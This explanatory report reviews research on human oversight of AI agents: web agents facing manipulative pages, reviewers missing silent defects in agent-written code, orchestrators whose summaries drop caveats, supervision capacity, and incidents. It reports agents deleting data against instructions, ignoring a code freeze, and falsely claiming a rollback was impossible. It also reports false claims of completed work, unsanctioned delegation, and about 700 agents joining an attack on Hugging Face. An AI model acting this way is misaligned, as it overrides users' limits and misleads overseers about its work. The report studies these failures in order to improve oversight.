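Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so the drop in the last row, from four people in ten to three in twelve, means little. Still, overseers often agreed to something they could have avoided when the decision was left to them. Several participants working alone accepted registration as normal because other websites require it. Someone who thinks an account is compulsory will also approve creating one when an agent asks.

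When oversight helped, it was often because participants were cautious. They stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, whether or not they had spotted the trick. This protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

Overseers also noticed manipulation slightly less often, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Although the whole page was on the screen, several had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One participant who later went back to the website said they would not have chosen the agent's bin bags, which might have been too small.

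The display added to the difficulty. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed changes. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked the cheapest product and asked whether that was correct.

### What would help

There is some evidence for listing assumptions. Participants in the second study praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. A line such as "assumes that the family does not live in Washington" would have alerted the aquarium visitors to the empty tick box, since they know where they live. But the third interface also listed assumptions, and people caught no more errors with it. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, whereas a working product would need a model that can identify its own assumptions. A list that leaves out half of them could be worse than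 no list, because a short list looks reassuring, though two participants became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions.

Several participants wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the affected steps. That seems more useful than just reading the list, since someone who spots the wrong residence could correct it without starting again.

The agent can also ask the user during the task, since nobody planning the aquarium question would think of the residence box beforehand. Tang and colleagues recommend that agents pause when a request is ambiguous or a page looks manipulative. Their participants wanted to choose among the best few options themselves. Pausing means more prompts, though, and people using coding agents have become less attentive as prompts pile up.

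For actions that change something on a website, the evidence favours checking the website itself. After the pizza order, a program could reopen the cart and compare its contents with the agent's report. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents in which misreported actions damaged users' trust, suggests flagging any mismatch between the agent's summary and the actual page. The user would then only have to notice a warning that the cart holds two items instead of three. A green tick could also depend on this check instead of the agent's report.

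Two simple signals can also help a user decide which finished tasks to open first, though neither shows what went wrong. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful ones 237. Advani's word-counting program, trained on earlier runs, scored 0.83 at separating false claims of success from true ones on tasks it had not seen, while the best model judge scored 0.65.

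The aquarium question has no cart to reopen, so the closest equivalent is the aquarium's own price page, set to the right day and place of residence. Participants in the third study especially liked the links from the trace to the websites. Some still wanted a search engine to look for information the agent had not found. A search engine lets a user look beyond the pages the agent visited, but she has to repeat some of the agent's search.

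## Reviewing code that an agent has written

When a coding agent finishes a task, it often submits the work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that becomes part of a project only when someone accepts it. The reviewer receives a diff of the changed lines, the automated test results and the agent's description of the changes. She is better placed than someone checking a web agent's answer about aquarium tickets, because she can see and run the whole product. She can also reject it before it does any damage. In the formula for preventing a harmful action, the first and last factors are therefore close to 1, and most of the uncertainty is about whether she notices the fault.

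Passing tests help a reviewer less than they seem to. A test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so it is evidence only about inputs that somebody thought of. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. An agent that overlooks refunds when it writes a billing program will probably overlook them in the tests too, and passing those tests would then be no evidence that refunds work.

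Developers know that tests have gaps, but many rely on them anyway. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, several of whom treated passing tests as a sign that the agent had done its job. One argued that if people could guarantee good tests, they would never need to look at the code. That may be true, but someone would have to think of every case that matters to guarantee that the tests are good.

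### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* measured how often people catch a fault that the tests miss. In its main experiment, 36 participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers arranged for the agent to produce correct code in two tasks, a visible failure in two and a silent defect in two. A visible failure made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem, while code with a silent defect passed them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read and edit it, run their own examples and question the agent.

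They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The paper reports that they readily identified the visible failures, but it gives no rate.

Participants were usually confident in their code even when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they handed over code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The paper gives no confidence ratings for correct code, so it is unclear whether silent defects made participants any less confident than usual.

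| Task | Silent defect | Test that would expose it | Fixed by | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | One member checks in to two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings arrive out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
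| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request appears further down | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

In the billing task, suppose a member has an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50. The correct total is zero, but the defective code returns $50. A participant might sensibly test an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 instead, but this would not reveal the defect because correct and defective code both return $50. Rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal it either.

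Many participants relied on general checks. One assumed the code was correct once the test cases and supplied checks passed. Another mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. A third noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they have been. Behavioural oversight is what they can be seen doing, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight means that they actually found and fixed the defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, so behavioural oversight was almost universal even though effective oversight was not. The 43 failures break down as follows:

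- In 29, the participant ran only the compulsory checks or general ones.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, a test exposed the defect but the participant did not realise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

When participants tested a risk specific to the task, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases. Most failures therefore happened earlier, when participants decided what to test. A reviewer would probably gain more from a list of requirements that no test covers than from a reminder to be careful. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests highlighting untested requirements but does not try it.

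People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair.

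A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

Working reviewers might do better or worse than the participants. They know their projects, and several participants said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher. But two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment began with faulty code. If faults are much rarer in real work, the research on rare targets suggests that reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

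### Whether reviewers stop looking

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers over months instead of a single session. It used records of pull requests that AI agents submitted in 2025 to projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The researchers selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and put each person's reviews in order. The sample contained 11,429 reviews.

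Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, a rise of 14.5 percentage points. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comparing each person's early reviews with their later ones, rather than only the first and last tenths, and counting every reviewer equally gives a smaller rise in approvals of 6.1 points. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

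The rise in approvals seems real, but it could be because reviewers looked less carefully or because the code had fewer problems to find. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call reflexive habituation, and they ran several checks on it.

The pull requests did not get smaller over the period, which makes it less likely that reviewers were just getting easier work, but the code could still have improved without getting shorter.

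In the same study, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests in January 2025 and 41.7% in July. For pull requests that people had written for the same projects, the approval rate fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about everything, but these figures are also what one would expect if the agents' code had improved.

Among people who reviewed the work of more than one agent, approvals rose by about nine points for each of three agents: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition AI's Devin. Approvals fell for a fourth agent, Cursor, but there was very little data on it. The rise across three agents is evidence against the explanation that only one had improved. However, all the main agents in the study received updates that year, so they may have improved together.

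The most useful check separates the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. If approvals changed because agents improved during the year, they should depend on the date rather than on how many reviews the person had already done. Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's record and found that experience mattered while the date made almost no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that better agents explain the change, but it is limited because experience and the date increase together for any one person. Half of the reviewers also had about 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two effects.

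Yu and colleagues rely heavily on the fall in comments, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as deeply. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer usually comments when she finds a problem. If the code contains fewer problems, she will approve more and comment less even if she reads every line. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time spent waiting, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

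Reviewers may also have learned where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done before they started the second round, and some had begun to suspect a trap. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, because they targeted their checks and understood the results better.

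*Habituation at the Gate* gives good evidence that reviewers approve more as they gain experience, but only suggestive evidence that they scrutinise less. The paper acknowledges that it had no measure of code quality over time and that rising approval would be rational if agents improved.

Other research suggests that reviewers are not generally lenient towards agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. If they still had doubts, 44% would block approval of AI-written code, compared with 19% for human code. These figures are self-reported, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Neither result contradicts Yu and colleagues,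 since a reviewer can start out stricter with agents than with people and still relax over time.

Many pull requests from agents may get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests submitted to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Other agents did all the reviewing for another 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16% or so. Some maintainers probably read the code without leaving a comment, so the true share with human review is higher by an unknown amount.

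### What developers do before, during and after a run

The records on GitHub begin when the agent submits its work, but much of the oversight that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues happens earlier. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most used agents daily, and twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

Before a run, developers listed things the agent must never delete and maintained a file of standing instructions about the project. They drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. When one developer could not get the agent to plan what he wanted, he wrote the crucial lines himself. Passi and Singh call this work steering.

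It also suggests another explanation for the rise in approvals. One developer called the instruction file his most important asset and said he was constantly improving it. If the reviewers on GitHub did the same, their agents' code would have improved as the reviewers gained experience, even without model updates, giving them good reason to approve more of it. None of Yu and colleagues' checks would have distinguished this from carelessness.

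The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. They sometimes glanced at its account of its reasoning, or became suspicious when a task took unusually long. At least one developer found that correcting the agent midway did not work, so she stopped it and started again with a better prompt. The tasks were mostly small, which made it easier to wait for the result. Developers who hand over a whole day's work might have more reason to watch.

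How carefully developers reviewed an agent's code after a run depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line for larger systems, because colleagues would expect him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reading unfamiliar code was slow, and one developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. If the agent fixed a fault, it might also have changed something elsewhere, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

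They coped by taking shortcuts. Besides relying on tests, they checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or skimmed the code for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he could see the code but lacked the knowledge that epistemic access requires. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents can misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

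Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for skimming a prototype, but it is harder to accept for relying on tests, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often handed over defective code that had passed tests.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

A reviewer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge made the same point about operators, whose skill fades without use, and here it is applied to the judgement people build by doing the work themselves.

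Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they do not measure. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired reviewers approve any code that comes with a fluent explanation, training will favour fluent explanations, and the next version's mistakes will be harder to spot.

The strongest evidence cited for lost skill is probably a multi-centre study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, because it concerns trained professionals doing their normal work. But it was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed, and spotting a growth on a live image is quite different from reasoning about a program. Another cited study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is at best indirect evidence of lost skill, since someone who hands over part of the writing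 has less to do. The cited research on operators who fall "out of the loop" mainly concerns losing track of the current situation, which can happen to someone whose skills are intact.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students who used the agent did the task faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, even though the agent had shown them diffs and summaries. When they then had to extend their program without the agent, their advantage largely disappeared.

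This shows that people understand code less well when an agent writes it, but not that they lose skill over the years. The agent's users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the fourth, which required them to predict how the page would change if someone altered a piece of code. That type is perhaps the closest of the four to reviewing.

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that 64% of the developers surveyed named skill degradation as a problem with AI tools. The same share reported significant learning benefits, so the survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

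*Looks Fine to Me* offers a small test of both halves of the argument, that oversight depends on skill and that using agents erodes that skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, which supports the first claim. People with more experience of agents did no worse than others, though one might expect them to do worse if heavy use had already eroded their skill. But the study had only 36 participants, who rated their own experience, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. At least for programmers, the first claim therefore has better support than the second.

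One view is that reviewers don't need to check everything. A team can let agents work freely on prototypes and save its best reviewers for changes to payments or passwords. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They treat expert attention as scarce and recommend limiting what an agent may do alone, automating any check that needs no judgement, and reviewing related changes together.

Selective review depends on choosing the right changes to review. Reviewers can't rely on their own confidence to choose them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants were as confident about the class schedule, where one of 12 fixed the defect, as about the attendance list, where three did. A rule based on what a change could damage seems safer, because a team can write it before anyone sees the code. Such a rule will still miss a change that looks harmless but breaks something important elsewhere.

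Selective review also does not keep people in practice. If agents do all the routine work, a junior developer may never acquire the judgement needed for difficult reviews. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. This takes back some of the time that agents save, and the paper includes no trial showing how much practice would be enough.

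They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, but warn that employers could misuse the results to rate staff. The practice resembles the extra displays that helped Becker and colleagues' searchers. A team that planted a few silent defects each month, and removed them before release, could also find out whether its reviewers were becoming less careful, which it can't tell from approval rates alone.

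## Agents that direct other agents

A developer who reviews an agent's pull request can read every line it changes, but someone who uses an orchestrator usually reads only a summary of what its sub-agents reported.

### From one request to one summary

In 2025, Anthropic described a system of this kind, the Research feature of its assistant Claude. Suppose a shop owner asks it which of her ten suppliers have recalled a product since 2024 and tells it to rely only on official recall notices. Based on Anthropic's account and the outline in The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, her request would pass through five steps. The mistakes in this example are invented.

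1. The lead agent, which is the orchestrator, analyses the request and devises a strategy. It might give each of five sub-agents two suppliers.
2. The lead agent briefs the sub-agents. Each has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), so it knows only as much of the owner's request as the lead agent passes on. If the brief omits "official notices only", a sub-agent may accept a supplier's own assurance.
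3. The sub-agents search in parallel. One may discover that the regulator has moved its notices to a new website while the other four go on searching the old one.
4. Each sub-agent condenses its findings for the lead agent. If a page did not load, the sub-agent might shorten "could not check this supplier" to "no recalls found".
5. The lead agent combines the reports into one answer, and a citation sub-agent handles the sources. The owner reads that nine of her ten suppliers have had no recalls. She cannot tell that nobody checked one of the nine.

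Sub-agents are supposed to leave things out. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that "the essence of search is compression", and the company recommends the design for material too large for one context window. But a sub-agent has to decide what matters before anyone has compared the reports, and the lead agent then shortens the reports without having seen the pages behind them. If each of the five reports should include one important caveat, and each of these two rounds of shortening keeps a caveat 80% of the time, 64% of the caveats reach the owner on average, and the chance that all five reach her is about 11%.

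Limits can fail even when the lead agent passes them on word for word. If the owner allows 50 euros for paid databases and the lead agent copies that limit into the briefs for five sub-agents, they can spend a total of 250 euros without any of them exceeding its limit. An automatic check at the handover, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can stop a task that the user never authorised, but a brief that omits a condition may still look authorised.

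*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, explains why sub-agents rarely catch such omissions themselves. The researchers borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. This range is wide for current AI systems, because a model generally complies unless a request clearly breaks one of its rules. Each agent in a long chain may therefore pass on a slightly wrong instruction. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous, and then to question whoever sent it or ask a person.

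Anthropic itself advised against the design when all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which it said is true of most coding tasks. It added that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time". That judgement was about 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better.

### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and left out cases in which it lacked the ability to do the task. From these they developed MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 categories of failure. A language model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

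| What the agent did | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Falsely reported an action as done | 679 | 10.3% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Delegated to sub-agents beyond what the user had authorised | 42 | 0.6% |

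The last category, unsanctioned delegation, includes starting unnecessary sub-agents and giving them excessive permissions. The other failures in the table can happen with a single agent, but they are harder to trace in a chain of agents. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files it had reported as finished. If a sub-agent makes a false report like this, the orchestrator may repeat it to the user as fact.

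These percentages are shares of the reported failures, so 10.3% means that about one in ten reported failures was a false claim of completion. They don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. An agent that failed at 10 of 1,000 tasks and one that failed at 500 could both produce the same figure. People are also more likely to post about something frustrating or unusual. In a check against human annotators, about 95% of the labels the model assigned were correct, but it assigned only about 66% of those it should have.

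A failure's share of the total can also change even if the failure is as common as before. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the monthly total over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, or users may have complained more about other problems, such as agents that kept running without making progress.

The 0.6% figure for unsanctioned delegation is especially hard to interpret because users can only report what they notice. A user who sees only the orchestrator's final answer may never learn which permissions it gave its sub-agents.

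Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Asked to recall a failure unaided, only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition. Each participant then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced such a failure. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, yet nobody had named it from memory. A category's frequency on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it, which is another reason not to treat the Reddit shares as rates.

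Participants also rated how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally judged the more severe failures harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). The severe failures that participants expected to miss included bypassing security controls, acting without permission, unsanctioned delegation and false reports of completed work.

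This fits the example of the unchecked supplier, but the survey measured opinions, not whether people caught anything. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and generally easier to notice than those who had only read about it. Categories that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to be rated more severe and harder to notice, which probably explains part of the correlation. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because experience changed severity ratings by less than one point on the five-point scale, while the average rating ranged from 1.8 for misstating what tools the agent has to 4.2 for bypassing security controls.

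Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy proposed after a failure, at 36% of proposals. This remedy is weaker with an orchestrator, which rewrites the user's instructions for its sub-agents. One participant had begun to review the agent's changes directly instead of trusting its summary. This avoids the problem with summaries, but the reviewer has to spend time on every agent.

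### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have a formula for the number of machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give it as:

agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. For AI agents, the closest equivalents are the time an agent works alone and the time a person needs to check the result and set the next task.

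If an agent works for 20 minutes and checking its work takes 4, one person can supervise 20 / 4 + 1 = 6 agents. While the first agent works, she checks the other five for four minutes each, and then the first is ready again. If a faster model does the same work in 4 minutes and checking still takes 4, she can supervise only 4 / 4 + 1 = 2 agents.

A person who takes four minutes to check each piece of work can do 15 checks an hour. Once she is fully busy, a faster agent doesn't increase the amount of checked work. To gain anything from the extra speed, she has to check faster or leave some of the work unchecked.

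The figure of six is also too high, since it leaves her no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With four agents, she would be busy for 16 of every 24 minutes, or 67% of the time. A fifth agent would raise this to 83%.

Cummings and Mitchell's own correction adds the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

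agents per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs her. If it waits two minutes for the first reason and four for the second, she can supervise 20 / (4 + 6) + 1 = 3 of the 20-minute agents instead of six. For the 4-minute agents, the result is 1.4, so she can supervise only one.

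In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones, and the delays that mattered more were those in which the operator had not noticed a problem. These lasted 264 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Including both kinds of waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% even with software that automatically armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Another version recommended changes to the schedule, and its users focused so much on improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

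The formula assumes that the machines are alike and work independently, and that the person deals with one at a time. Sub-agents often violate the first two assumptions. One may finish in a minute and another in an hour, and a mistake in the lead agent's plan can affect them all. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, also lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents.

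Neglect time is also harder to define for an AI agent than for a robot whose navigation slowly drifts. An agent may work well for 19 minutes and delete the wrong folder in the 20th, so its neglect time should end before its first irreversible action, even if that comes after one minute. The formula also counts every check as successful, however superficial. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent more than four minutes, on average, on tasks where they missed the defect, so a four-minute check may not catch much.

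Cummings and Mitchell offer their result only as an upper limit. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, says that existing fan-out models are often inaccurate and overly optimistic, partly because their variables mix the robot's ability with the person's behaviour.

An orchestrator seems to get around the limit, since the person supervises one agent instead of many. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) proposed a similar arrangement for drones, in which the operator deals with a mission manager while automation handles flight and navigation. In one study they review, operators who made only mission-level decisions could control up to 12 missiles. But the arrangement depends on the lower levels working, because if navigation fails,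 the mission fails too. The shop owner likewise supervises only one agent, but her answer depends on five searches she does not see.

Some groups of agents are already far larger than these figures. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI recognised their role only about a week after the attack ended, according to reports that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published in August.

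### Where the checking goes

When people cannot watch every agent, they need other ways to check what agents do. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that once a person stops supervising each step, checking moves into the permissions, records, checkpoints and repair procedures around the agent. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox because an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but accountability then depends more on these other checks.

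The shop owner saves an afternoon of searching, but someone still has to decide beforehand which notices count as official, and the system has to record which pages it could not load. If a customer buys a recalled heater, someone has to find out where the search went wrong. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a short summary can hide the decisive step, and that the system that did the work may also write the explanation that justifies it. Both risks apply to her case.

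Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see what outsiders can learn about these safeguards. The middle column below shows how many documents clearly described each safeguard or function. The last column also includes documents that described it only partly.

| Function | Clearly described | Clearly or partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 55 |
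| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 60 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 46 |
| An independent checker | 4 | 40 |
| A way to undo or repair effects | 2 | 40 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 29 |

The contrast is large in the middle column and much smaller in the last one. Many documents mentioned human review or rollback without specifying when review took place or which effects someone could undo. How serious the gaps appear therefore depends on how much credit a vague description deserves, and one person made most of those judgements. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents rich in technical detail, and many research papers had no reason to describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo limit their conclusion to public information because companies may have safeguards they don't publish.

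The audit therefore gives some evidence that outsiders can more easily see what agents do than how anyone would stop or correct them. It does not measure whether the work of checking has moved or how much of it remains. Some of that work can disappear. For example, a program can look up ten company names in a recall database in seconds, a task that used to take a person an hour. But someone still has to choose the right database and answer for the result, which seems to be the more defensible part of the claim.

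The remaining work may also fall on people who never chose to use an agent. The customer with the recalled heater has no access to the trace and may not know that an agent was involved. He would need to know which company is responsible and how to demand a correction, so a more detailed trace for the shop owner would not help the customer.

### Passing on authority and responsibility

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for the delegation chain, so that an agent that hands over work also passes on limits and remains answerable for the result. Four proposals in their broad framework apply directly to the problems above.

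- An agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If not, it should split the task further until each part is verifiable.
- Each agent should pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. A sub-agent that searches for recalls might get read-only access to two websites and no access to the shop's accounts.
- If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, B should monitor C and send A a signed report. A then has to judge how well B monitors C, ideally with the help of an outside body that certifies B's methods.
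- At certain points in the chain, an agent should either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Tomašev and colleagues call these points liability firebreaks.

The first proposal would help the shop owner most. The lead agent could require a copy of the official search page for each supplier, instead of asking for recalls in general. A page that had not loaded would then fail the check. But verifying every part does not show that the parts cover the whole task. If a supplier sells under two names and the lead agent assigned only one, all ten checks could pass and the answer would still be wrong. It may also be impossible to divide some tasks, such as open-ended research, into parts that anyone can verify precisely.

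Narrower permissions limit the damage an agent can do even when no one notices its mistakes. They cannot prevent an agent from writing a false summary, because that takes no special permission.

The signed report has the same weakness as any other summary. The example in *Intelligent AI Delegation* records only that a sub-task was completed, its quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A signature would show who sent the report, but A would not learn from the report why the score was below 1. Certification might give A more reason to trust B's scores in general, but it would not show whether this one is right.

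Liability firebreaks are meant to address what Tomašev and colleagues call an accountability vacuum. They doubt that a user can reasonably audit a sub-agent many steps away, and they warn against placing human experts in a delegation chain merely to take the blame. Under the first option, the user would have one party to hold responsible. But an AI agent has no money of its own, so in practice a company or an insurer would have to cover its liability. The framework would also require some agents to put down a deposit before they start, which they could lose if the delegator successfully challenged the result within a fixed period. A missed recall might come to light only months later. If the period had ended by then, the proposed consequence would be a lower reputation score, which would not compensate the customer with the heater.

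The second option, stopping to ask, brings back the approval prompt. To limit approval fatigue, Tomašev and colleagues would let routine steps run without approval and require more effort from the person, such as a written justification, when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This depends on the system recognising uncertainty, and the sub-agent that wrote "no recalls found" gave no sign that it was uncertain.

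Nobody has yet shown that the whole framework works. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, describes it as a conceptual treatment that leaves implementation open. Zhu and Cai find that two existing standards for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, help different systems work together but do not establish that delegation between those systems is trustworthy.

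Companies may also adopt less of the framework because verification takes time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents competing on price and speed may skip it. They therefore want mandatory checks for sensitive work, such as financial transactions and health data, and a minimum level of reliability for all users, so that people with less money do not have to rely on unchecked agents.

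## Stopping an agent that is already deleting data

When permissions and approval prompts fail to block a harmful action, someone has to stop the agent before it does more damage and then restore what it destroyed. Three incidents between July 2025 and February 2026 show how this can go wrong. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database, Amazon had a 13-hour outage that the Financial Times blamed on a coding tool, and an OpenClaw agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's email while she told it to stop.

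### A freeze the software could not enforce

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app by telling Replit's agent what he wanted. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the product. He warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, by SaaStr's count, but it kept changing code. On the ninth day, Lemkin returned to the project and found that the agent had deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

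Lemkin had no chance to stop the deletion, because it was over before he knew about it. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text for the model to follow. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the version he was testing shared a database with the live app.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes. Lemkin got his data back, but accounts differ on how. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he recovered it manually, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on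 backups and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

### Four messages from a phone

Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", used OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new text. Compaction removed her instruction to wait for approval.

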